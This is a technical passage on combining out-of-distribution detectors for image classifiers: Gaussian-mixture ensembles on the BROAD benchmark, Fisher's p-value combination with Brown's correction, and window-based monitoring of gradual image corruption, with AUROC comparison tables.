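When detectors fail on different families, using several at once can help. Guille-Escuret and colleagues built ensembles larger than the fast five-score one. For the vision transformer, they chose eight scores that weren't too strongly correlated on ID images and fitted a mixture of ten Gaussians to them. They chose scores similarly for the ResNet-50.

This selection used no outliers, which limits tuning leakage. Some leakage is still possible because the default settings for ODIN, one of the scores, came from earlier tests on new classes.

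| BROAD, AUROC | New classes | Attacks | Synthetic | Corruptions | Several classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, best single (Mahalanobis, last layer) | 97.4% | 74.8% | 69.0% | 83.3% | 63.4% | 77.56% |
| ViT, ensemble | 95.0% | 82.7% | 78.5% | 92.8% | 73.3% | 84.42% |
| ResNet-50, best single (SHE) | 76.7% | 68.4% | 63.9% | 89.8% | 60.9% | 71.93% |
| ResNet-50, ensemble | 80.4% | 75.2% | 62.4% | 90.6% | 60.8% | 73.87% |

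On the vision transformer, the gain is 6.86 points and comes from more than one family. In every family, the ensemble is within 3 points of the best single detector, and it beats all the single detectors on synthetic images and on photographs with several classes. Its lowest family score is 73.3%, compared with at most 65.2% for any single detector.

On the ResNet-50, the gain is 1.94 points in the table but 4.04 in the paper's text. The larger figure is the gap to ReAct (69.83%), even though SHE scores higher. The ensemble also does no better than SHE on its weakest family, so an operator worried about photographs with several classes gains nothing from it.

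A mixture of Gaussians can use even a detector that ranks images in the wrong order. If photographs with several classes get unusually *low* Mahalanobis scores, for example, their combination of scores is still unusual. This may be part of why the ensemble, when used with the vision transformer, does well on those photographs even though one of its members scores only 26.1% on them. However, the eight-score ensemble can take almost 14 times as long to run as the ResNet-50 alone.

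### Combining p-values

Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, use methods from meta-analysis, which statisticians developed for pooling the results of separate studies. They convert the score from detector i into a p-value, pᵢ, the share of ID reference images with a score at least as unusual. This puts all the detectors on the same scale. Fisher's method then combines k of them into

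F = −2 Σᵢ ln pᵢ,

and a large F means an unusual image.

Suppose two detectors both give p = 0.05. Then F = 12.0, and if the detectors were independent, only 1.7% of ID images would get a value this high. But if the second detector is a copy of the first, it adds no evidence, so the correct figure is still 5%. Brown's correction adjusts for this by using ID data to estimate how correlated the detectors' scores are. It changes the threshold but not the ranking of images, so it doesn't affect AUROC.

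Dadalto and colleagues combined 14 detectors on a ResNet-50 and tested them on Bitterwolf and colleagues' cleaned outlier sets. They report eight sets separately, which makes it possible to average them by family:

| AUROC | Near (3 sets) | Far (5 sets) | All eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's method | 82.9% | 93.9% | 89.8% |
| MaxCos (best single average) | 80.2% | 93.3% | 88.4% |
| ReAct | 80.8% | 91.3% | 87.4% |
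| Corrected Mahalanobis | 82.9% | 83.9% | 83.5% |
| MSP | 80.0% | 85.6% | 83.5% |

The overall gain of 1.4 points is small, like the ResNet-50 gain on BROAD. The family scores are stronger evidence for the ensemble. It matches the corrected Mahalanobis detector on near sets and slightly beats MaxCos on far sets, while no single detector in the table does well on both.

It does less well on SSB-hard, where it scores 75.8%, compared with 78.2% for the corrected Mahalanobis detector alone and 75.5% for MSP. One reason may be that uninformative detectors dilute a strong signal. If one of 14 independent detectors gives p = 0.001 and the others all give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.28. Fisher's method also counts unusual scores in one direction only, so a detector that ranks an outlier as extremely familiar raises the combined p-value. The Gaussian mixture doesn't have this restriction.

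A smaller ensemble can do better if the tester knows which outliers to expect. The best four detectors for SSB-hard reach 79.7%, and the best four for SSB-easy reach 92.0%, compared with 91.0% for all 14. The two groups have no detector in common. Dadalto and colleagues searched for these groups using the test outliers, so the figures are a best case that a tester should not expect to match.

Most of the benefit comes from combining detectors rather than from the choice of method. Averaging the standardised scores gives 89.3%, half a point below Fisher's method. An operator with only two detectors can use an even simpler rule and flag an image if either detector does. Setting each threshold to flag 2.5% of ID images keeps the total flagged at or below 5%, and the operator can still see which detector flagged an image.

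### Combining images

When a shift affects many images in a row, as a dirty lens does, a tester can judge the images as a group. Dadalto and colleagues measure the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of scores in a recent window of images and that in a reference window of 1,000 ID images. With recent windows of eight images, this measure perfectly separated windows containing only images from new classes from ordinary ones, although single images were much harder to tell apart.

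They also simulated gradual damage by increasing the severity of the ImageNet-C corruptions over time. Averaged over windows of 64 images, the score from Fisher's method had a correlation of 0.96 with the classifier's accuracy, which an operator can't normally observe. MSP did equally well, so this task didn't need an ensemble. A high correlation was also easier to achieve because the damage only increased, so any score that rises with severity would follow the falling accuracy. A harder test would include changes that don't affect accuracy, to measure how often the monitor raises false alarms.
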